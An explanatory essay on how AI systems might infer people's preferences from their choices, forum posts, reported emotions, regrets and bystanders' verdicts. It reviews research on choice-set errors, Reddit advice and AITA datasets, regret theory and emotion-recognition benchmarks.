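People don't always know that they are choosing. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that a robot can interpret much more of human behaviour as choices between options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it on. If shoes are lined up by a front door, somebody put them there and preferred that to leaving them in a heap. If a carpet has no footprints on it, people have probably been walking round it, and the robot should too.

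Their method needs the set of options, C, and a rule they call a grounding function, g, which translates each option into something the person could care about. For example, switching the robot off translates into the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing translates into the robot carrying on. The noisy-rational formula stays the same, except that u(c) becomes u(g(c)).

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences from the choice, as the reader of the post did. As b becomes very large, the person stops making mistakes, and the robot can conclude that the chosen option was at least as good as every other option in the set.

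The grounding function matters because people praise and scold a robot according to what they expected, so their feedback does not always show whether it did well or badly. Someone with very high expectations may scold a robot that performed quite well. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a scolding as a preference for what the person expected over what the robot did.

People also choose what to say, so the instructions they didn't give can be evidence about what they want. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, the robot could obey by standing still all day, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

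*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to booking flights. Suppose a customer's favourite of three flights is expensive and with the airline JetBlue. If she calls it "the JetBlue flight", she is probably loyal to JetBlue and may still like cheap flights. A program that looked only at which flight she chose might conclude that she likes to pay more.

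The researchers paired online workers and gave one member of each pair hidden preferences over features such as price, airline and number of stops. That player described the flight they wanted from three on the screen, and the other player had to book it. Over several rounds, the pair scored more if the second player could guess the right flight without asking. The 813 games produced 2,568 descriptions.

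Lin and colleagues' program treated each description as partly identifying a flight and partly conveying the speaker's general tastes. It was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than programs that treated the words only as identifying a flight.

The woman's post contains the same sort of clue. She writes that she wanted to stay near her dad, though she could have described the same decision by saying that she wanted to keep her flat or her job. The inference is less certain than for the flights, because both players could see all three flights and earned points for making themselves understood. Neither condition holds for a forum post. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can easily get an unstated set of options wrong and so infer the wrong preferences.

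### Assuming the wrong options

Suppose the woman had written only that she had decided to keep her flat, a few streets from her father's house, and had left out the job. One reader thinks she may want to be close to him, in which case moving in with him has a utility of 2, the flat 1 and another city 0. Or she may want to keep her distance, in which case moving in has a utility of 0, the flat 1 and another city 2. The hypotheses start out equally likely and b is 1. In reality the father has no spare room, so her only alternative was the other city. The answer depends entirely on what the reader assumes:

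| Options the reader assumes she had | Probability that she wants to be close to him |
|---|---|
| The flat or another city (correct) | 73 per cent |
| The flat or moving in with him | 27 per cent |
| All three | 50 per cent |

A reader who imagines that the daughter could have moved in concludes that she is avoiding her father, when the opposite is true. A reader who assumes all three options learns nothing but is not misled.

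Freedman and colleagues studied such mistakes by simulating people who crossed a grid with patches of lava on it. Each person took the best route available. A robot then inferred the person's preferences from that route and planned its own route to satisfy them. It based its inference on either the set of routes the person had actually chosen from or a wrong set. The researchers measured regret, or how much worse the robot did with the wrong set than with the right one, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2.

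They classified the mistakes by how the assumed set differed from the real one, and by whether the best route in either set was open to the person:

| Was the best option open to the person? | Error in the assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
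| No | Does both | 2.059 |

In all five cases the median regret was zero, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The averages in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they had to be. If the person would pick the same thing from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The expected regret is therefore zero as long as both mistakes are equally likely. A particular mistake can still do harm, because the gains and losses cancel only on average.

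Regret is much higher in the last row, reaching 24.7 in one trial. Here the person's best available option can also be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed that they had rejected several shorter routes with less lava, and inferred that they preferred long routes through lava. The reader who thought the woman was avoiding her father made the same kind of mistake.

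Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming a large set, because it is then less likely to leave out options that the person really rejected. They note that they mostly drew the sets at random, which isn't how people overlook options. The result was less encouraging in their one experiment with a more realistic oversight, where adding a single option to the set led to a regret of 0.666. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere.

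In both the peanuts example and the example of Shah's career as a fireman, the observer adds an option that the person never considered. So the advice to assume a large set of options works best if the set is limited to those the person might plausibly have thought of, which are far fewer than those they could have taken. A written account helps most when the writer mentions which options they had in mind.

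### A hundred thousand dilemmas

Advice forums contain many such accounts. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) collected over 100,000 dilemmas, each with two options, for *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. Most came from r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers what to do. The rest came from four smaller advice forums and a survey of Americans. The survey dilemmas raised much the same considerations as those on r/Advice.

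The researchers used GPT-3.5 to identify forum posts that described a choice between exactly two options, name the options, and write three benefits and three drawbacks for each. They then scored these reasons on 207 attributes that earlier research had linked to decisions, such as money, tradition, anger and belonging. To do this, they used SBERT, a program that converts each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how close each reason was to sentences they had already written describing good and bad examples of each attribute.

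*The Structure of Choice* (Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides about the same research, shows the effect on a single post. A married father of two is unhappy because his wife has lost interest in him, and he asks whether to leave or stay for the children's sake. GPT-3.5 correctly identifies these two options. But among the drawbacks of leaving, it lists the financial and logistical difficulty of divorce, which he doesn't mention. He may well have this in mind, but the model added it based on general information about divorce. He also writes that he has been tempted to have an affair, and explains why he won't. Reducing the post to a choice between leaving and staying omits this third option, which he considered and rejected.

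Bhatia and colleagues checked the extraction by showing people 100 of the posts from r/Advice along with the model's output. The participants judged 95.51 per cent of the option descriptions and 90.29 per cent of the reasons to be accurate. These are good results for an old and cheap model, but the participants judged only what the model had written, so the figures don't measure how often it missed something. In another test, people agreed with SBERT in 98.53 per cent of cases about which of two reasons better reflected an attribute, although the researchers had made this easy by pairing one of the reasons most similar to the attribute with one of the least similar.

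The most common conflicts were between money or work and other people. Family closeness often competed with freedom and intellectual development, and stability competed with both money and romance. With sex and romance excluded, the most frequent trade-off was between family closeness and security on one side and pragmatism and financial prudence on the other.

Unlike her, most of these posters hadn't chosen yet. They listed their options before they knew how things would turn out, so hindsight couldn't change the list. But because they hadn't yet decided, their posts show which considerations conflict but not which ones prevail.

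To study that, Bhatia and colleagues asked 300 people to imagine themselves in eight of the r/Advice dilemmas, all of which set family against financial prudence, and to rate how strongly they preferred one option to the other. They then modelled each person's ratings by assuming that the utility of an option is the weighted sum of its attributes:

u(option) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …

Each x is the option's score on an attribute, and each w is how much that person cares about it. The researchers first reduced the 207 attributes to a smaller number, because eight ratings are too few to estimate 207 weights. The model's average R², the share of the variation in a person's ratings that it accounts for, was 0.24. It was 0.14 both with randomly generated attributes and with the unprocessed text of the posts.

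The random attributes did that well only because a model with several adjustable weights can fit eight ratings partly by chance. So the evidence that the extracted attributes capture something real is the gap between 0.14 and 0.24, which is statistically solid but modest. A second experiment, with 300 new people and dilemmas about marriage and money, gave nearly the same result.

In another test, the researchers took one dilemma at a time and predicted people's ratings of it from their ratings of other dilemmas with similar attributes. This avoids fitting separate weights to each person's eight ratings. The R² was 0.14 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second, while predictions from random attributes, or from age and gender, stayed below 0.02. Both R² values are low, but people's ratings of similar dilemmas still predicted their judgments far better than their age and gender did.

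In each of two more experiments, about 300 participants read a single dilemma, listed their thoughts in the order they occurred, and then made a choice and rated their preference. Afterwards they marked each thought as a benefit or a drawback of one of the options. Their thoughts resembled the attributes the researchers had extracted from that dilemma more than those extracted from other dilemmas, which suggests that the extraction captures what people consider.

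The balance of benefits and drawbacks also predicted the ratings, with an R² of 0.42 in one experiment and 0.32 in the other. Some of this may be rationalisation, because people marked their thoughts after they had chosen. When language models marked the thoughts instead, the R² fell to 0.34 and 0.17, which was still higher than for models based on eight demographic variables or five personality traits. Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, since people already leaning one way tend to think of reasons that support it.

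All four experiments used hypothetical choices, and people might choose differently in real life. Bhatia and colleagues also acknowledge that people can't always report what influences them, so the posts may leave out some of the considerations that affect people's decisions in real dilemmas.

Some posters later report what they did. If researchers could match enough of those updates to the original posts, they would have the options as the poster saw them beforehand and a choice for which the poster had to give something up.

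## Reported feelings and regrets

Forum posters who return to report how a choice turned out usually also say how they feel about it. Such a reaction can express how the event felt, whether the person would make the same choice again, or what they want other people to think. These often differ, so the reaction may be less direct evidence of a preference than it seems.

A man might write that having a tooth pulled was the worst half-hour of his year, even though he booked the appointment himself and would do it again. His complaint is good evidence that he dislikes pain, but no evidence that he regrets going. If he knew beforehand roughly how much it would hurt, the complaint even suggests that he badly wanted to be rid of the toothache.

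A woman who cries at a friend's funeral may have wanted very much to be there. She is grieving because her friend died, which she couldn't change by staying away, and she would probably have felt worse if she had missed the service. A program that attributed her grief to going to the funeral would infer that she would rather have stayed away.

A man posts a photograph of a jumper his aunt knitted and writes that he loves it. His aunt reads his posts, so this one is decent evidence that he cares about her feelings, or about not looking ungrateful, but poor evidence that he wants another jumper. The same words in a private diary would be much better evidence about the jumper.

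### Collecting good and bad events

Writers often don't say how an event made them feel, because readers can infer it. Someone who writes that she was hit by a car doesn't need to add that she was unhappy about it. In *Acquiring Knowledge of Affective Events from Blogs using Label Propagation*, Ding and Riloff (2016) use the term "affective events" for events that people typically associate with a good or bad emotional state. They built a program to collect such events from 872,805 personal blog posts.

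The program first reduces each clause to an event made up of a subject, verb and object, so "They had a big dinner party" becomes "they, have, party". It skips 45 verbs for states of mind and the like, such as "hate" and "know", and keeps only events that occur at least 50 times, which leaves 40,608 events.

A second program, which Ding and Riloff had trained on labelled tweets, then looks for sentences with an obviously positive or negative tone. These get a score of +1 or −1, and everything else starts at 0.

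The main program links each event to the sentences that contain it. It also links neighbouring sentences, on the assumption that they usually share a mood, and events that occur in the same post. A child getting hurt and a child crying, for example, should often appear together. The scores then spread along these links:

score(v) = Σ w(v, n)·score(n) / Σ w(v, n)

Here v is an event or a sentence, n stands for each of its neighbours in turn, and w(v, n) is the strength of the link between them. So each new score is a weighted average of the neighbours' scores. For example, an event with equally strong links to two sentences at +1, one at 0 and one at −1 gets a score of 0.25. The program resets its original sentences to +1 or −1 after each round and stops when the scores settle, or after 100 rounds.

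To test their method, Ding and Riloff excluded events that the tone program could already label by itself and had three online workers judge the rest. Their network of links was right about 90.0 per cent of its 100 most strongly scored events and 82.8 per cent of its top 460. A simpler method, averaging the tone of every sentence that mentioned an event, achieved 86.0 and 80.0 per cent, so the network added only a few points.

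One of the program's mistakes was to classify having weather as a good thing, because bloggers write "we have nice weather" and the program had dropped the adjective.

The test also favoured the program, because it covered only the events about which the program was most confident. In *Weakly Supervised Induction of Affective Events by Optimizing Semantic Consistency*, Ding and Riloff (2018) tried the same method on randomly chosen events. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was only 46.7.

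The new method links events by meaning instead of by where they appear. It connects each event to the five whose wording is most similar, and connects negated events to their opposites. It also links events that share a part, so the labels for having a birthday party and attending one can affect each other. It keeps one prepositional phrase when describing an event, because going to the beach is very different from going to prison. The method starts with labels from existing tools and adjusts them until linked events agree as well as possible. This raised the average F1 from 66.3, for the starting labels alone, to 71.4.

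Even a perfect score on the test events would leave the dental patient's preference unclear. Annotators were told to label an event positive if it was "desirable, enjoyable, pleasant or beneficial". Having a tooth pulled is beneficial but unpleasant, so it fits both the positive and the negative definition. Ding and Riloff give going to a funeral as an example of an experience that most people would assume to be undesirable. Going to a funeral does feel unpleasant, but people often want to go anyway.

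Ding and Riloff offered labellers the label "mixed" for events that some people consider positive and others negative, but not for events that one person finds both good and bad. The labellers agreed on it for only one of 1,500 events, and Ding and Riloff dropped it.

### What strangers expect people to feel

Two datasets from 2018 went further by separating feelings from motives. *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018) contains 24,716 short event descriptions, mostly from stories, blogs and books, with the people in them replaced by "PersonX" and "PersonY". For each event, three online workers wrote why PersonX might have done it, how PersonX might feel afterwards and how anyone else involved might feel. For example, PersonX might drink a cup of coffee to wake up, and then feel alert.

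*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) extended this to 877,108 if-then statements covering about 24,000 events. For example, if PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, then PersonX wanted to be nice and will feel good, and PersonY will feel flattered. A separate entry records what PersonX will want to do next, which in this example is to chat with PersonY.

Separating motives from reactions would help with the dental patient, whose motive was to stop the toothache and whose reaction was pain. But neither dataset records whether he would make the same choice again. ATOMIC's "want" entries come closest, but they cover only what people want next, probably a painkiller in his case.

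The more serious limitation is that the workers were not describing anything that had happened to them. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of PersonX giving PersonY a gift, after which PersonY might feel grateful or thankful. People are supposed to feel grateful for a gift, and the man with the jumper wrote that he was, but no entry of this kind can show whether he meant it.

The quality checks don't help with this either. In Event2Mind, workers' agreement about whether there was any motive or reaction was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rashkin and colleagues defend this level by arguing that someone who has just taken a test might feel relieved, stressed or both. In ATOMIC, other workers judged 86.2 per cent of a sample of entries valid, which means that one stranger found another's guess plausible.

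Sap and colleagues asked workers for the statements instead of extracting them from existing text because, as Riedl observed about stories, people leave out what everyone knows. The result is a useful record of what people expect one another to feel. A reader could use it to make a first guess about a stranger, then revise that guess based on what the stranger wrote.

The technology behind both projects is now outdated. When Sap and colleagues trained programs to write such statements about new events, judges accepted only about 48 per cent of the best program's suggestions.

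### Asking the person who was there

More recent studies have compared readers' guesses with what the writers report. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from the 123 Americans who wrote them, and asked the writers to mark which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each post expressed. Other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then guessed the writers' answers.

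Human readers and language models both did poorly at inferring authors' emotions. The average F1 across emotions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.28 for readers who differed from the author in at least two of age group, sex and race, 0.32 for readers who matched the author in all three, and 0.40 for the language models. Telling the models the author's age, sex and race made almost no practical difference.

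Readers were good at identifying an author's feelings when the post included words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did much worse with posts like one that introduced a ringneck dove called Toki. The author had marked that post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

The low scores may exaggerate the problem, because with so many labels to choose from, a reader can easily pick joy where the writer picked excitement. Li and colleagues also suspected that writers had chosen some of their own labels carelessly, but kept those labels because nobody can check what another person felt.

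Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used longer accounts and newer models. They had 1,000 people in Britain and the United States describe a recent event that had moved them, in about 95 words on average, and then label their own emotions. For half of the accounts, five strangers also guessed at the emotions. The researchers scored each guess against the writer's labels, story by story:

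| Who guessed | F1 for negative emotions | F1 for positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.564 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.630 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | 0.490 |

The models were better than people at recognising what had hurt a writer but worse at recognising what had been good about the experience, often missing hope, gratitude or inspiration. For the woman at the funeral, a model might record her grief but miss her gratitude that so many people came, even though that gratitude is part of why she would go again.

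Mixed feelings were also common in Sun and colleagues' data. Of the 1,000 writers, 771 reported negative emotions and 456 reported positive ones, so at least 227 reported both about the same event. A single positive or negative label would leave out part of what each of these writers reported.

The study is based on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate an event, including whether it helps or hinders what they want, how far they can control it and who is responsible. The theory makes it reasonable to infer preferences from feelings, but it also implies that a reader would have to know how the person evaluated the event. The models had most difficulty judging responsibility, control and certainty. These judgments distinguish regret from disappointment, since people generally regret what they think they could have done differently.

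The writers had also explained their evaluations. When Sun and colleagues gave the models these explanations, every model better predicted the writers' ratings of the event on such questions. Most models got worse when they had to make up the explanations themselves. GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions fell by 0.103, perhaps partly because the models tended to invent overwrought explanations. A person's own explanation of why an event mattered is therefore worth keeping, since a model's guess is a poor substitute for it.

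One caution is that a chatbot interviewed the writers and assembled the accounts from their answers. The accounts are tidier than forum posts, and the writers were under no pressure to please a friend or relative.

### A formula for regret

Regret involves a comparison with something that didn't happen, so it seems to carry more information about preferences than pain or joy does. Economists have a theory of it that dates from 1982, when David Bell published one version and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden another. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give Bell's formula as follows, in slightly different notation:

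U = y + f(y − z), where f(r) = 1 − exp(−λr)

The value of the outcome the person got is y, the value of what they would have got from the other option is z, and r is the difference between them. U is the overall utility once the comparison is included. The parameter λ, which is greater than zero, sets how sensitive the person is to the difference. If the two outcomes are equal, f is zero. If the person got the better outcome, f is positive, which is "rejoicing" in the theory's terms. If they got the worse one, f is negative, which is regret. Falling short of the alternative by some amount always lowers utility more than beating it by the same amount raises it.

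Suppose staying near her father is worth 1 to the woman who turned down the job, and λ is 1. Her utility depends on what the job would have been like, even though her life is the same either way. If the job would have been a disappointment, worth 0, her utility is 1 + 0.63, or 1.63. If it would have been excellent, worth 1.8, her utility is 1 − 1.23, or −0.23.

She will never know how the job would have turned out. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, therefore average over the outcomes the rejected option might have had. If the two possibilities are equally likely, her regret and rejoicing average −0.30, so she feels more regret than rejoicing. She still made the better choice, because the job was worth only 0.9 on average before regret, and once regret is included the averages are 0.70 for staying and 0.32 for going.

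So a person can regret a choice, correctly believe that it was the right one, and be ready to make it again.

### Avoiding regret in advance

People may also choose to avoid regret, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Koch and colleagues describe two experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but in the other, most preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

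No fixed utilities for the two sums can explain both choices. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first choice requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) to be less than 0.2 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 shows that this means u(3,000) is less than 0.8 × u(4,000).

Regret may explain both choices. Someone who gambles and loses in the first experiment knows they could have had $3,000 for certain, whereas someone who loses in the second can tell themselves that the other gamble would probably have failed too. Koch and colleagues find that Bell's formula reproduces both choices if λ is, for example, 0.003 or more.

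If this is right, an option's utility depends on what else was on offer. The simple noisy-rational model used so far gives each option a utility that doesn't depend on the alternatives. A reader using that model might conclude from the first choice that people care little about the extra $1,000, when they really dreaded having given up a certainty.

Regret can also make preferences circular, so that a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No consistent set of utilities for the outcomes then exists. Koch and colleagues avoid this by having people rank whole situations, which include both what the person got and what they would have got otherwise. In their scheme, "near my father, having missed a splendid job" and "near my father, having escaped a dreadful one" count as different situations. That seems realistic, but a reader has to infer far more from the same few sentences.

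Regret can't be the full explanation, however. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan discuss a similar puzzle with prizes of up to $5 million. When researchers set out the same gambles with the shared outcomes side by side, most people stop contradicting themselves. The formula gives the same result for both layouts, so those people at least weren't following it.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

People use the word "regret" both for poor decisions and for good decisions that turned out badly. Suppose two brothers each turn down a guaranteed 50 for a ticket that might win 100. The first brother's ticket has a 90% chance of winning, so it is worth 90 on average, while the second brother's has a 10% chance and is worth 10. Both tickets lose. Each brother has nothing but could have had 50, so Bell's formula gives them the same regret.

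Two brothers who each turned down a sure fifty for a ticket that lost may both write "I should have taken the fifty." The first had good odds and was unlucky, and he would be sensible to take the same ticket again. The second had poor odds and probably made a mistake, unless he enjoys long odds. A reader who took the first brother's sentence as a preference for safe money would get his preference backwards, and could correct the error only by knowing the odds as he understood them when he chose.

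Expressions of regret can be misleading in large collections of text, because people who chose well but were unlucky also write about it. Suppose 100 people buy a good ticket, which has a 10% chance of losing, and ten people buy a bad one, which has a 90% chance. About ten of the first group lose, and nine of the second. If every loser writes a regretful post and nobody else does, just over half of the posts come from people who chose well, and a program trained on them would learn that both tickets are bad choices.

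### Regret at different ages

What people regret also depends on how long ago they made the choice. In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people regret their actions more than their failures to act in the short run, but that the reverse is true in the long run.

If people's writing shows more regret over actions at first and more over inaction later, posts from the week after a decision and memoirs from thirty years later will support different conclusions about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of people who move to another city regret it after a month, compared with 20 per cent of those who turn down the chance. After twenty years, the figures are 15 and 35 per cent. A program trained mostly on forum posts written soon after the decision would infer that people prefer to stay, while one trained on autobiographies would infer that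 they prefer to move.

More text wouldn't settle the disagreement. A program could at least record how long after the event each account was written and compare accounts written after the same delay. But the dates don't show whether a person is a better judge of what she wanted after a month or after twenty years, so the program would have to assume an answer.

It isn't always clear what counts as an action, either. The woman's decision to turn down a job could count as an action, because she refused an offer, or as an inaction, because she stayed where she was. The pattern suggests that her regret will fade if she thinks of the decision as a refusal, but may grow if she thinks of it as a move she never made.

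### Finding regret automatically

Programs can search written accounts for regrets. In SemEval-2020 Task 5, research teams competed to build programs that pick out counterfactual statements, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. The ReDDIT dataset sorts Reddit posts by whether the writer regrets something they did, something they failed to do, or nothing.

Detecting counterfactuals and detecting regret overlap only partly. "If I'd left at eight, I'd have caught the train" is a counterfactual, but the writer may not mind having missed the train. "I wish it hadn't rained" expresses a clear preference about the weather but no regret about a decision. "I regret everything" expresses regret but contains no counterfactual.

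Gilovich and Medvec's finding makes ReDDIT's distinction between actions and inactions useful. But this label wouldn't separate the two brothers, because both regret something they did. To tell them apart, a program would have to find what the writer knew at the time, which is often stated in another sentence or not at all.

### "I still think about it"

The woman's post ends: "It's been a year and I still think about it." There is no counterfactual here and no word for regret, so a program that looked for either would have nothing to go on. A human reader will probably sense regret anyway, and several different preferences would fit the sentence:

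- She now wishes she had taken the job, and would take it if the offer came again.
- She would stay again, but is sorry about what it cost her. The calculation with Bell's formula describes someone like this.
- Her situation has changed. If her father has since died or moved away, she may want the job now without having been wrong about what she wanted then.
- "It" is her sister's remark. She is quite happy about the job and still hurt that her sister said she was throwing her life away.
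- She would like the people on the forum to tell her that she did the right thing.

The sentence is still weak evidence about the choice itself. With the invented figures used earlier (70 per cent of people in her position put the father first, and b is 1), her refusal alone made it about 86 per cent probable that she puts her father first. If 40 per cent of women who do so still think about the job a year later, compared with 60 per cent of women who wanted the job more but stayed anyway, the probability falls to about 81 per cent. That she still thinks about the job is therefore far from proof that she had wanted it more all along.

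## Verdicts of bystanders

The woman's sister thought she was throwing her life away. If the sister had no plans of her own for their father, her remark is a verdict and shows that she disapproves of the choice. It doesn't show that she would have taken the job herself, since people often expect more of their relatives than of themselves. It also doesn't show that the woman would have been happier in the other city, or that their father wanted her to stay, since many parents would rather see their children do well far away.

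A bystander's verdict, like an author's approval of a character, is better evidence of a norm than of what the bystander wants to do. Many people would like to leave a dull wedding before the speeches but think badly of a guest who does. A verdict most clearly shows a preference about how other people behave, since someone who condemns guests for leaving early would presumably rather they stayed.

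"Throwing your life away" also sounds more like an accusation of foolishness than of wrongdoing. A stranger might think that the woman had every right to refuse the job but was foolish to do it. If we asked the stranger only whether she had done wrong, we would miss the second judgment.

### How the forum works

Researchers who want many verdicts usually use r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Its founder, Marc Beaulac, recalls in WHYY's *What’s fueling the rise of AITA* that he wanted someone outside his social circle to judge a dispute before he spoke up about it. One person replied and told him he sounded right. The forum has since grown to more than 22 million subscribers, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025).

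Commenters answer with one of five labels and usually give their reasons. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, counted the labels in part of their collection of posts:

| Label | Who the commenter thinks is in the wrong | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Not the asshole | The other person | 54.4% |
| You're the asshole | The poster | 29.8% |
| No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 4.8% |
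| More information needed | The commenter can't tell yet | 2.1% |

Other readers vote the comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the label from the highest-scoring comment (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). The official verdict is therefore one commenter's opinion, which other readers may have upvoted because it was fair or because it was funny.

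Commenters mainly judge the poster, and they know the other person only from the poster's account. In one post from *Scruples*, the poster opened the door to a salesman, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude. Seven commenters disagreed and chose "not the asshole", which Lourie and colleagues record as a judgement that the salesman was in the wrong. But all he had done was knock, so the commenters may have meant only that the poster had done nothing bad. We can't tell whether any of them would have closed the door themselves, and the salesman presumably wanted to give his pitch even though they sided with the poster.

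Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons for studying the forum. The conflicts are familiar, unlike the runaway trolleys of moral philosophy, and the people involved decide how to describe them. Commenters talk to one another, not to an experimenter whose opinion might influence them. Some stories may be made up, but this matters less for verdicts than for choices, because commenters can still judge an invented story sincerely.

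### What people ask strangers to judge

The *Scruples* collection has 32,766 posts from late 2018 and early 2019, with 626,714 judgements. These judgements don't show how serious an offence is, so Lourie and colleagues also paired actions from the posts and asked online workers which was less ethical. For one pair, all five workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

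To find out what the disputes were about, Nguyen and colleagues used a program to sort 102,998 posts into 70 groups according to which words tend to occur together. They then read examples from each group, named the groups and merged the duplicates, which left 47 topics covering about 94 per cent of the posts. Communication and relationships were the most common topics. Most posts combined at least two topics, such as family and money.

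The researchers found no simple link between a story's wording and the verdict on it. Words about independence were associated with less blame for the poster in posts about communication and money, but with more blame in posts about time and work. The verdicts also drew on fewer considerations than the stories did. People who wrote about family and religion often used the language of both loyalty and sanctity, while the top comments concentrated on sanctity. Someone who kept only the verdicts would miss that loyalty mattered to the posters.

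In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. They read several hundred posts to draw up a list of 29 kinds of dilemma, had 1,227 people apply the list to 5,090 posts, and trained a program on the results to label the rest. A post could belong to more than one kind. The most common kind, in 44.2 per cent of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Relational omissions (not doing something that the other person wants or expects) appeared in 24.0 per cent.

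Relational omissions are a good test of whether verdicts follow preferences, because by definition somebody's wish may have gone unmet. On average, 23.6 per cent of the verdicts on these posts went against the poster, the lowest figure for any of the 29 kinds, compared with 31 per cent for all posts. If a mother wants her son home for Christmas, he refuses, and the forum sides with him, the verdict shows that strangers think he was entitled to refuse. It isn't evidence that his mother didn't mind. A program that learned from such verdicts that refusals do no harm would often be wrong.

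Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people may worry more than they need to about setting boundaries. That may be right, although the commenters heard only from the person who refused.

Cheating drew the most condemnation, at 45.3 per cent, followed by deliberate dishonesty at 43.2 per cent and being judgmental at 42.7 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for intentional harm. The lower figure for harm doesn't mean that people would rather be hurt than lied to. The researchers point out that the worst harms are probably missing from the forum, because people who have committed them don't need to ask for a verdict.

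Reddit's users are younger than the public, so Yudkin and colleagues also asked 510 Americans, sampled to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Other people then judged these accounts. Across the 29 kinds of dilemma, the survey and the forum correlated at 0.73 in how often each kind came up and at 0.68 in how wrong people thought it was. These figures compare averages for whole categories, which can agree even if people disagree about many individual cases. For individual posts, the forum's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with those of the online workers. Only three or four workers judged each post, so chance would have lowered this figure somewhat.

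### Reading a divided vote

Suppose the woman had taken the job and left her sister to look after their father. She asks the forum whether she was wrong, and 60 of 100 commenters side with her. The other 40 may believe that grown children owe their parents more than this. They may instead share the majority's values but picture a frail man of ninety while the majority pictures a fit man of sixty, or some of them may have read only the title.

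Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a split as even as 60 to 40. If everyone who read the post properly sided with her and the rest answered at random, it would take 80 careless commenters out of 100 to produce 40 votes against her, because the other 40 would side with her by chance. A split of 95 to 5 would take only ten. So a small minority could easily be noise, but a large one probably means that people disagree.

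The comments can help show what bystanders disagree about, which the 60–40 split alone does not. If the woman adds that her father is 62 and plays tennis twice a week, and most of her critics then withdraw their criticism, they had disagreed with the others about the facts. If they reply that a daughter belongs near her father however fit he is, the disagreement is about values.

Many posts get too few verdicts to measure the split accurately. Half of the posts in *Scruples* have eight or fewer. Even if 80 per cent of a community would side with a poster, there is a 20 per cent chance that five or fewer of eight randomly chosen commenters will. A vote of five to three might therefore come from a community that is evenly divided or from one that mostly agrees.

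The simplest way to use such votes is to keep only the majority's answer. This treats a vote of 60 to 40 the same as one of 98 to 2, and a program trained on the result would be as confident about the woman who left her father as about someone who had robbed their father. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which compares people's verdicts with those of language models, instead gives each of 22,451 posts from 2024 a score between 0.5, for an even split, and 1, for unanimity.

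A program that predicts verdicts can also be unsure in two different ways. If it gives a probability of 0.5 that a commenter will blame the poster, it may have no idea which way the community will go, or it may be confident that the community will divide evenly. Lourie and colleagues separate these by having the program give each label j a positive number, αⱼ, from which they calculate the label's expected share of the votes:

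expected share of label j = αⱼ / Σα, where the sum runs over all the labels

A larger sum means a more confident prediction of the shares. With two labels, values of 1 and 1 give an expected share of 0.5 each, and so do values of 50 and 50. But the chance that ten commenters will all agree with one another is 18 per cent under the first pair and 0.3 per cent under the second, because the second pair puts nearly all the probability on a close to even split in the community.

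Lourie and colleagues tested whether a program predicts votes better when trained on the full vote shares instead of only the majority label. They scored it with a penalty that falls as its predictions get closer to the actual votes. Giving all five labels equal probability results in a penalty of 1.609. The language model RoBERTa scored 1.043 when trained on majority labels and 1.027 when trained on the full shares, and BERT improved from 1.081 to 1.053. Treating every vote as a separate example made RoBERTa very slightly worse, probably because a few posts with thousands of votes then dominated the training.

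These gains are small, and the programs are old. The researchers also estimated that an ideal program that knew exactly how the community would divide on each post would still have a penalty of 0.735, because it couldn't know which side the next commenter would take.

### When people see how others judged

Most commenters on the forum can read earlier comments before writing their own, but everything above treats their verdicts as independent.

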